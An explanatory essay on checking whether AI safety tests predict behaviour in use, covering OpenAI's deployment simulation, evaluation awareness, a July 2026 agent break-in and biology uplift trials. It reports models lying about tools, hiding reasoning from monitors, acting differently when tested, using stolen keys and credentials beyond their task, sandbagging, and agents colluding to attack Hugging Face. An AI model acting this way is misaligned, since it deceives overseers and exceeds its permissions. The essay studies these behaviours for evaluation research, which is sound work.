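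For the invented entry, the developer would have to run each of its 1,000 prompts perhaps 100 times and grade 100,000 answers. If fewer than ten prompts ever fail, the developer has too few points to fit the line and must run the prompts more often. Jones and colleagues went up to 500 runs per prompt in such cases. The forecast also assumes that requests after release come from the same source as the test prompts. An attacker who studies the model's replies and adjusts the next request breaks that assumption, and Jones and colleagues did not test how much this would affect the forecast.

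## Checking that behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use

Jones and colleagues checked their forecasts of rare failures against larger sets of test prompts, but a safety claim is usually about what happens once people are using the product. A test supports such a claim only if it has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict a later outcome outside the test. An employer who hires by exam can check this by comparing exam scores with job performance a year later. An AI developer can make a similar comparison after a release because it can see its own traffic, and OpenAI published one in 2026.

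### Replaying old conversations with a new model

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call deployment simulation. Before a new model is released, they have it answer messages that real users sent to its predecessor.

1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model, keep everything up to that message, and delete the rest.
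2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking yet.
4. The researchers fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That frequency is the forecast.
5. After the release, they run the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compare the results.

If someone spent six messages planning a diet with GPT-5.2, for example, GPT-5.4 receives those messages along with GPT-5.2's replies, and writes only the next reply. The simulation therefore can't show how the conversation would have gone if GPT-5.4 had written every reply. Simulating several replies in a row brought no meaningful improvement in early experiments.

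Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason before they answer. They excluded business customers, OpenAI employees, temporary chats, the coding agent Codex, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI improve its models with their data. The forecasts therefore describe only the remaining ChatGPT traffic.

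They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern what the model writes, such as hateful content, help with violent crime, or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. One of these is "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do sums while acting as if it had run a search. Another GPT-5 model graded the responses.

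### How close the forecasts came

These are six of the 20 results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

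The simulation correctly forecast that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2, but its forecast for calculator hacking was too low by a factor of 21. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

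To find out where the errors came from, Williams and colleagues also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Because the users and their messages were the same, any remaining gap between the simulated and observed rates had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the large errors. If it had reproduced real conditions perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the simulation ran on different software from ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. A later round of forecasts would show whether they are right.

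### The 92% figure

OpenAI's system cards report a benchmark of challenging prompts, drawn from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Williams and colleagues tested whether changes in the benchmark score predict changes in misbehaviour in use, across the nine categories that the benchmark covers. In 13 cases, the real rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one release to the next. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases (92%), and the challenging prompts predicted it in 7 (54%), about the rate expected by chance.

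The gap is less certain than the percentages suggest. Three of the benchmark's six misses were ties on extremism, where every model had a perfect score, so the benchmark couldn't predict anything. Of the remaining 10, the simulation got 9 right and the benchmark got 7. For the 14 smaller changes, the challenging prompts did slightly better, with 9 correct against 8, though some of those changes were too small to matter.

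Before a release, a developer also can't know which rates will change by at least 1.5 times, only which changes the simulation forecasts. By the published figures, the simulation forecast a change of at least that size in 12 of the 27 cases and got the direction right in 10. That record is still useful, and it is closer to what a developer could promise in advance.

### What the team registered in advance

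Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 and the statistical tests they would use to judge them. Registration stops researchers from adjusting a prediction after seeing the outcomes. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found and corrected two mistakes in the numbers for the rival methods, both of which had made the simulation look better by comparison.

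The study compared the simulation with two alternatives, the challenging prompts and the assumption that each rate would stay where it was under GPT-5.2. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, did not significantly beat either (p = 0.13 and p = 0.64). The April forecasts clearly beat the challenging prompts (p = 0.006), but after the corrections the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047), and the researchers say that result should not count as confirmation. No version significantly beat the assumption of no change.

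The assumption of no change is hard to beat because in many categories GPT-5.4 misbehaved about as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation came closer than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. I take this as fair evidence that replaying conversations helps to spot large changes, but not as evidence that it predicts smaller ones better than the previous model's rates do. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the history that makes this comparison possible.

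### What this means for ordinary safety benchmarks

The study also provides a rare check on a benchmark reported in system cards. All four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 had a failure rate of 0.0% on the challenging extremism prompts, so someone comparing their scores would have concluded that nothing had changed. In use, the rate per 100,000 replies went from 0.1 to 2.0, then to 0.8 and 4.6, though the first three figures imply only a handful of cases each.

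The ratio between the failure rate on the benchmark and the failure rate in use also varies by category. GPT-5.4 failed on 6.7% of the challenging prompts about sexual content and 16.9% of those about violence. In use, the rates were 110.2 per 100,000 for sexual content and 13.7 per 100,000 for violence. The benchmark rate was therefore about 60 times the rate in use for sexual content and about 1,200 times for violence. Violence had the higher failure rate on the benchmark, but its rate in use was about one-eighth that of sexual content.

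Williams and colleagues tried to convert benchmark scores into real rates, using the relation between the two in earlier models. For non-violent crime, GPT-5.4 had no failures on the benchmark, and the conversion predicted a rate of 0.7 per 100,000, but the observed rate was 11.4 per 100,000.

So a score on deliberately hard prompts, which OpenAI never presented as a rate in ordinary use, can also mislead about whether a new model is better than the old one. OpenAI still recommends hard prompts for rare, severe harms, which replaying conversations is poor at finding. OpenAI puts the detection limit for replaying at about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays.

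Replay is better at finding common misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues say the automated audit would have caught it before release. They call this limited evidence because it concerns one fairly common behaviour that they looked for in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. This supports a claim that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, provided that the audit detects every kind that appears at least ten times.

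### What the comparison leaves open

The same graders produced both the forecasts and the observed rates. A grader that misses some kind of bad advice will miss it both before and after release, and the two numbers will still agree. The study therefore shows that replaying conversations can predict what the graders will flag. It did not measure whether users came to harm, so the observed rate is also a proxy for harm, though a much closer one than a score on invented prompts.

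For the honesty categories, the grader also reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. A model that reasoned less openly would look more honest than it is.

A model's misbehaviour rate can also change over time. Williams and colleagues found that rates under a single model often varied more from week to week than between successive models. Changes in OpenAI's standing instructions to the model and in what people ask may each explain part of this. A developer who publishes a rate in use should therefore give the dates it covers.

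Finally, OpenAI employees chose the data, ran the simulation and graded the results, and the conversations are private, so no outsider can repeat the work. The study covers only one company's models and benchmark. Another developer's hard prompts might predict real behaviour better or worse, and readers can't know which until that developer makes a similar comparison.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

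In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026), who also worked on the main study, tested whether outsiders could do something similar with WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to older OpenAI models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to let researchers publish their chats. They had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared how often the models misbehaved with the rates in ChatGPT.

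The forecasts were off by a factor of about 3 on average, and 95% fell within a factor of 11, which is surprisingly good for such old conversations. In the main study's comparison on three models, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data. Forecasts from WildChat identified the better of two models 64% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough to settle a close comparison. Errors were about 37 times larger on six categories connected with tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools, than on the rest. WildChat consists mostly of short chats, so an auditor would need different data to forecast how an agent behaves.

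Sheahan and Carroll also ranked 15 models from four companies by having GPT-5.4 judge their replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts. For the 11 models that also appeared in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's automated alignment audit, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Petri stages elaborate scenarios to provoke dangerous conduct, so the agreement could mean that everyday chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour. It could also mean that Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday faults. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which explanation is right.

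They also concede that an OpenAI judge may be "marking its own homework" when it grades OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models in almost the same order, but that judge was o3, another OpenAI model, so the concern remains.

### Agents that use tools

Replaying a chat is easy because the new model only has to write text. Replaying a coding agent's session is harder because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, and its next step depends on what comes back. Testing an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage the developer wants to predict.

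Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools. They gave it the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and permission to look things up but not to change them. They then showed a judge model one real continuation and one simulated one and asked which was real. The judge picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

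The coding-agent part of the study used about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI staff had given to Codex. Simulating GPT-5.4 on its own tasks produced misbehaviour rates close to the real ones. This is weaker validation than the chat forecasts received, because it shows only that the simulation can reproduce a known model's behaviour. The study also gives forecasts for GPT-5.5 as a coding agent, but doesn't compare them with GPT-5.5's later behaviour.

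### GPT-6 Astra on internal coding tasks

OpenAI used the tool-simulating version to support one of the main claims in the GPT-6 Astra card, which is that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models continued the same 54,218 internal coding tasks, and a monitor graded each result for severity. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or switching off monitoring. Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above and Sol received 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the reduction runs from about 30% to 70%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

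Milder flags fell too, from 19.46% of tasks to 13.62%, but flags for searching for passwords and other credentials went up. In one of the serious cases OpenAI describes, a user asked Astra to look into duplicate notifications, and Astra took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages.

There are two reasons to be careful with the 53% reduction. First, the monitor judged misbehaviour from the chain of thought, and OpenAI reports elsewhere in the card that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Some of the improvement could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor no longer detects. Second, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being in a test in 9.6% of the tasks, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. When OpenAI dropped the tasks in which either model had shown such awareness, the reduction was about 57%,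 which is somewhat reassuring, although this filter can't remove tasks in which a model recognised the test without saying so in its reasoning.

OpenAI warns that the results are most useful as a signal about risk inside the company, and not "as a direct measure of external deployment safety". Its engineers set different tasks than the public does, on different systems. The warning is in the detailed section on the simulation, while the overview at the top of the card cites the result to support the general claim that Astra is better aligned. The overview says that the tasks were internal but doesn't explain how much that matters.

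### How researchers measure evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may change its behaviour, so the results may reveal little about how it usually behaves. Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was real or a test, searched the chain of thought for statements about being tested for alignment, and searched it for "metagaming", any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

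| | Copy calls it a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| A public coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The first column shows whether a model can recognise a test when asked, and the others show what it mentions unprompted. A model might recognise nearly every test but mention this in only a few. The copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as questions worded like an exam. Replayed conversations lack most of these clues because real people wrote them, which may be the method's greatest advantage over ordinary tests.

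Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, found that Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Because of these rates and the three-day test period, Apollo did not consider the low level of misbehaviour it saw to be substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

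A model that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking challenges where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge. It often considered that the setting might be fake, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in the simulation. If it attacks only when it rightly believes that nothing is real, the result is much weaker evidence of how it would behave on real networks. The institute doesn't find this very reassuring, because in earlier security incidents, models from other companies overstepped after wrongly stating that parts of their surroundings were simulated.

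### What happens when researchers suppress the awareness

Researchers can check whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour by trying to remove that awareness and observing what the model does. Anthropic did this in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which flagged a suspected test or refused to continue about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that Anthropic looked for patterns of activity inside the model linked to ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and found that they had grown stronger during training. Anthropic then damped these patterns while the model was running, a technique called activation steering.

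The model voiced suspicion much less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested accounted for only part of the model's improvement. It suspects that noticing a test reminds the model of its ethical principles, and that the model isn't trying to fool the tester. That may well be true, but the motive hardly matters to someone relying on the test score, because real users would still get the less careful behaviour.

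Steering is imprecise. Damping a pattern for "fake or suspicious content" might also make a model less wary of real fraud, which could explain some of the added misbehaviour. Anthropic has continued with the approach. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how the company searches a later model's internal activity for awareness of being tested that the model doesn't mention, and studies the effect of suppressing it.

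The problem remained in November 2026, when outputs from Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed more suspicion of being tested than those from other recent Claude models. The same two models did very well on a test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed-off environment for running programs). According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

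A model that suspects a trap has a reason to stay inside the sandbox, so part of that drop may not carry over to real work. Suspicion probably doesn't explain the whole drop, because Claude Opus 5.5 voiced it less often and did almost as well, at 3.3%. Anthropic also relies on evidence from outside staged tests, such as monitoring during training and reviews of transcripts from its own staff's use.

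### The Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents misbehaved even though they knew they were being tested, and their main motive seems to have been to learn how the evaluators scored the test.

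OpenAI built the tests closest to this conduct only after the incident, so no earlier system card could have reported their results. One test uses the hardest problems from ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark at the centre of the incident, and adds a tempting target that is off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards and at its highest reasoning setting, attacked that target in 55.4% of runs. In 43% of a sample of its runs, it speculated about other agents and how to contact them. OpenAI picked the problems on which cheating is most tempting, so these rates don't represent ordinary use. But they suggest that the tendency was easy to find once someone thought to look for it.

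Replaying ChatGPT conversations would have helped little, because they contain nothing like hundreds of agents stuck on nearly impossible hacking problems. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that replay can miss dangers that arise from new abilities and don't show up in old conversations. The break-in also happened during testing, whereas most scores in a system card measure how the finished product treats its users. The Astra card now has a section on the risks of running the model inside the company, including a set of alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it.

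### From "very low" to "low"

In September, Anthropic also cited incidents of this kind as the reason for raising its alignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". It referred to its August 2026 risk report for the reasoning and did not attribute the change to a worse test result. A developer that revised its ratings only in response to its own benchmarks would have had no reason to change this one.

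The rating was still "low" in November, for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz tentatively agrees with it but worries about how Anthropic reached it. The company describes only what has changed since the last assessment, which he finds sensible given how often it releases models. But he fears that each change will look too small to matter, and that Anthropic will keep using old arguments after they have stopped being credible. By his account, Anthropic accepted in November that the new models' greater abilities weakened two of the eight claims in its argument, but decided that the conclusion had enough other support.

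## Judging the claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Alignment risk ratings cover what a model might do on its own initiative. Developers also have to judge how much a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and they often claim that it could not help enough to matter. Because nobody can test that claim by letting someone try, developers have to argue from tasks that are harmless and usually much easier.

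### The form of an inability argument

Engineers in dangerous industries present this kind of reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) sketches a safety case for an AI model based on an "inability argument", the argument that the model cannot cause serious harm even if it tries. The paper offers this sketch as an illustration and does not claim that such an argument would be sound.

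Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out an inability argument for hacking. It has six parts.

1. The feared act. The developer names an attacker, a method and a target. In the template, someone without technical training uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. The steps the act needs. Here there are two, finding a weakness and exploiting it.
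3. Proxy tasks for those steps. The template uses "capture the flag" exercises, in which the solver searches a practice system for a hidden string of text. The developer needs evidence, from experts or experiments, that success in the exercises goes with success in reality.
4. A line. The developer finds out how novices and apprentice security specialists score without the model, and sets the line at the apprentices' level.
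5. The result. The model scores below the line, whether it works alone or with a person.
6. The conclusion. The model cannot raise a novice to the level of an apprentice, so it adds no unacceptable risk by this route.

The developer starts with the attacks that require the least skill. If the model cannot help with those, it probably cannot help with more sophisticated ones.

Goemans and colleagues also list ways each part could fail. A developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to pick tasks the model does badly on. Governments may keep some methods of attack secret, so the developer may not know which steps to test. Volunteers in an experiment may be less determined than real attackers. The template covers only familiar kinds of attack. For new kinds, it relies on monitoring after release, which may come too late if people have already downloaded the model.

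The template treats each claim as either true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest probabilities might be more accurate. If each of the six parts had a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole argument would have only about a 74% chance of being right.

### What a failure shows and what a pass shows

A rule-out test is a test so much easier than the dangerous act that failing it is evidence that the model cannot do the act, just as someone who can't boil an egg can't cater a wedding. Passing the test is little evidence that the model can do the act, because the act requires much more than the test does.

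The table illustrates this with invented numbers. The first two columns give the chance that a model passes, depending on whether it could help with the harmful act.

| | Model that could help passes | Model that could not help passes | A failure divides the odds of danger by | A pass multiplies them by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test, run well | 99% | 30% | 70 | 3.3 |
| Easy test, run badly | 60% | 20% | 2 | 3 |
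| Easy test after saturation | 99% | 95% | 5 | 1.04 |

In the first row, a failure is strong evidence that the model lacks the capability, because a dangerous model would hardly ever fail. In the last row, the test is saturated, meaning that nearly every model passes it. A pass then provides almost no information, and failures are too rare to be of much use.

Passing a harder test doesn't necessarily show that a model has a dangerous capability, because the test may not measure everything an attack requires. A model that outscores experts on difficult questions about viruses has shown that it knows a lot about them, but an attack might also require laboratory skill, the right materials and months of troubleshooting. Passing would be nearly conclusive only if the test included every step that the attacker couldn't manage alone.

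### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the prompting, tools, training and repeated attempts that a tester uses to bring out a model's full ability. If the tester does this badly, the model may fail a task it is able to do, as in the second row of the table.

Testing methods can greatly change a model's score. Zach Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, describes hacking tests that Meta ran and other researchers repeated with better elicitation, raising the model's success rate on one set of tasks from 5% to 100%. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, so they don't show how common the problem is. He accepts that Meta's model had no dangerous hacking ability, but Meta's tests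 could not show that.

On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that some of its early tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason before answering or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities was low.

Weak elicitation undermines a passing result less than a failing one, since a model that passes has evidently done the task. But the score still understates how much help the model could give. A developer can't safely argue that its model passed the test but falls short of the harmful act the test stands in for, because the model might have done much more with better prompting.

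A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. They recommended training the model on examples of good answers, which should bring out an ability it was hiding, though this can fail if the examples are poor. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Mythos 5.1 had found no sandbagging. It also reported that the model was among the best it had tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, so the absence of signs of sandbagging there is somewhat less reassuring.

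### The biology scores of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic judges biological and chemical risk against two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make and use a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace scarce experts in work on new weapons. The September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 sets a cutoff for each automated test.

| Test | Threshold it bears on | Line | Mythos 5.1 |
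|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Long virology task 1 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Long virology task 2 | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Getting past the checks on DNA orders | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 targets | 1 of 10 |
| Designing genetic sequences and predicting their function | CB-2 | 75th percentile of 57 skilled people; a second line at the best person | Above the first line |
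| Predicting whether altered virus shells will assemble | CB-2 | A simple use of an existing specialist program | Above the line |

On the virology questions, Mythos 5.1 scored more than two and a half times the experts' average. A test like this can no longer rule out a dangerous capability in Anthropic's strongest models, since Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. It also hardly distinguishes the models from one another. Under the older version of the test software, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56, so the software update reversed their order. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful.

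The DNA test is the only CB-1 test on which Mythos 5.1 scored below the threshold, and Anthropic plans to drop it. The company is increasingly concerned that the results "are not meaningful proxies" for whether a design would work biologically. The automatic grader can reject approaches that might be valid and pass ones that would do nothing. Because Anthropic doubts the test's construct validity, it has no trustworthy result showing that the model fails an automated CB-1 test.

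Anthropic says that these passes, together with its other evidence, support the view that Mythos 5.1 may have CB-1 capabilities, and it treats the model as if it does. That seems right, because high scores leave the developer without grounds for saying that a novice would fail with the model's help, even though they can't show that a novice would succeed.

### The CB-2 judgement and the experts

Anthropic denies that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-2, even though the model passed a line on both automated tests for that threshold. The denial is consistent with those results because the company describes both tests as early indicators, "necessary but insufficient" for the ability to design new biological sequences or predict how they behave. Anthropic could have ruled out CB-2 if the model had failed the tests, but since it passed, the company needed other evidence, which it got from people.

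Experts in biology and chemical defence worked with the model on dangerous scenarios and rated its help from 0 to 4. A 2 means the model saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means using it is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it offers rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody gave it a 4. The median rating in biology was 2. Two chemistry experts found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0.

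Anthropic also lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying:

- The model rarely produces ideas that reviewers find new.
- It goes along with whatever framing the user supplies and presents overoptimistic plans.
- It sometimes misreports what published studies found.
- It gives estimates without expressing doubt and proposes plans that ignore the limits it was told about.

In the red-teaming, users who knew how to challenge the model tended to catch its errors, while other users carried them into later work. This supports Anthropic's conclusion, because a model that needs an expert to check it can hardly replace one. But the weaknesses also depend on elicitation, since better prompting and software partly remedied them. Most sessions also used the earlier helpful-only snapshot, which may exaggerate the weaknesses.

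One exercise is evidence against the claim that the model can't stand in for a specialist. Anthropic's partner, Frontier Design Group, paired five biologists with specialists in using language models and gave the teams 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an invented disease. Two teams had an expert in plant disease and three had a general microbiologist. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' plans apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the expert teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in expertise. With five teams, the result could easily be luck, but the task resembles real research more than any of the automated tests does.

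*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.1 is probably below CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of them in chemistry. Anthropic gave outside groups access to the model to assess other risks, such as autonomy, but has disclosed no independent assessment of CB risk.

The review also questions the elicitation on the sequence-design test. The human participants had two to three hours, and the model had a million tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), worth about $50. The review estimates that people received two to ten times the model's resources. At the wages it quotes, $150 to $250 an hour, the full time allowed would be worth six to fifteen times the model's budget. Anthropic could answer this objection by showing how the score changes when the model gets a larger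 budget.

### The trial with 153 novices

High scores on biology questions do not establish whether a model would help a beginner do laboratory work. The research organisation Active Site and its partners tested this in the largest trial of its kind so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone.

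For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The participants had to work out the methods and choose the materials themselves. The first group could use the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

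The main outcome was whether a participant finished the three central tasks. Four people with models finished them (5.2%), compared with five people without models (6.6%). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.759).

The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models may therefore have no effect on the chance of success, but they probably don't triple it.

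So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed an important effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A developer that cites "no significant difference" as proof that the model didn't help would be misreading the result.

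The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did the tasks separately instead of joining them into one project. Having to obtain materials and set up a laboratory probably makes real attempts harder than the trial. But the participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and a determined person could get much better at it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst case for the most advanced models, and those models are now more than a year newer.

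### What the trial says about biology questions

Both groups in the trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the people with models found them less useful as the weeks went by. Models had already outperformed experts on biology questions when the trial began, so a reader who knew only those scores might have expected the models to make a large difference.

Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons. Experts write the test questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or notice that an answer is wrong. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a video than from text. Participants may also not have used the models well, since 40% never uploaded a picture. Those who used the models more were not more successful in the cell-growing task. These problems are similar to those in the Oxford trial of medical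 advice, where people using the models did worse than the models did alone.

The trial weakens the case for inferring danger from a high score, but it gives little support for inferring safety, because its result is uncertain and later models may be more useful in a laboratory. For a developer, a high score on biology questions is best read as a sign that this kind of test can no longer determine whether the model has a dangerous capability.

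### Computer tasks and later trials

Language models help much more with work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts had also been tested on four of the sets, and novices with models did better than they did on three.

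Models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a trial with unskilled users can underestimate what a model offers someone who lets it work on its own. Goemans and colleagues likewise recommend testing a model both with people and as an agent.

The two results are compatible. The September review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) takes them to mean that models may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work. It adds that people with some university training in biology may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The trial with 153 people may therefore not have studied the group that a model would help most.

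The division between computer work and laboratory work may also be less firm than it looks. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology and programming, and the leading models already match or exceed experts on them. In a real laboratory, a robot assembled DNA by following instructions written by an older OpenAI model. A person with access to such equipment needs fewer of the manual skills that held the novices back.

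Most earlier studies with human participants were too small to support firm conclusions. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes two laboratory studies in its comparison, with eight and ten participants. One found no evidence of an effect, and the other found a trend in favour of AI but was too small to confirm it. A study of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 found improvements of 2.53 and 1.70 times, respectively.

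A more recent trial, run by the AI company Reflection in November 2026, tested whether its new model, Beam, would help a novice more than Kimi K3, a model that people could already use. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small study in which novices wrote plans for a hypothetical biological threat and graders checked them for 14 elements that a workable plan would need. The result was not statistically significant. The study covered only one threat and involved no laboratory work.

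A comparison with an existing model can support the claim that a release adds little to the existing danger. It does not measure how large that danger is, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference between the two models. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but these are at an early stage.

### Results without reasons

In 2025, Stein-Perlman mainly criticized AI companies for reporting scores and then announcing that a model was safe, without explaining how the scores supported that conclusion. OpenAI gave results for its model o3 on four biology tests. It said that one test was nearing saturation, and on the other three the model matched or beat the experts. OpenAI nevertheless concluded that o3 was only "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices. It did not say what score would have led it to conclude that the model could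 already do so.

Anthropic's reasoning about Claude Sonnet 4 had a similar gap. The company repeatedly said that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous. But a model can be weaker than a dangerous model and still be dangerous. Stein-Perlman also notes that when Anthropic released an earlier model, it declared one biology test saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. It later reported that Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 were below the threshold on this test, without mentioning the earlier statement.

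One reader replied to the post, defending high thresholds because the tests leave out long-term memory and learning on the job, which real work requires. That is a fair reason to set a threshold well above the level of human experts, but it doesn't justify leaving the threshold unexplained, which was Stein-Perlman's complaint.

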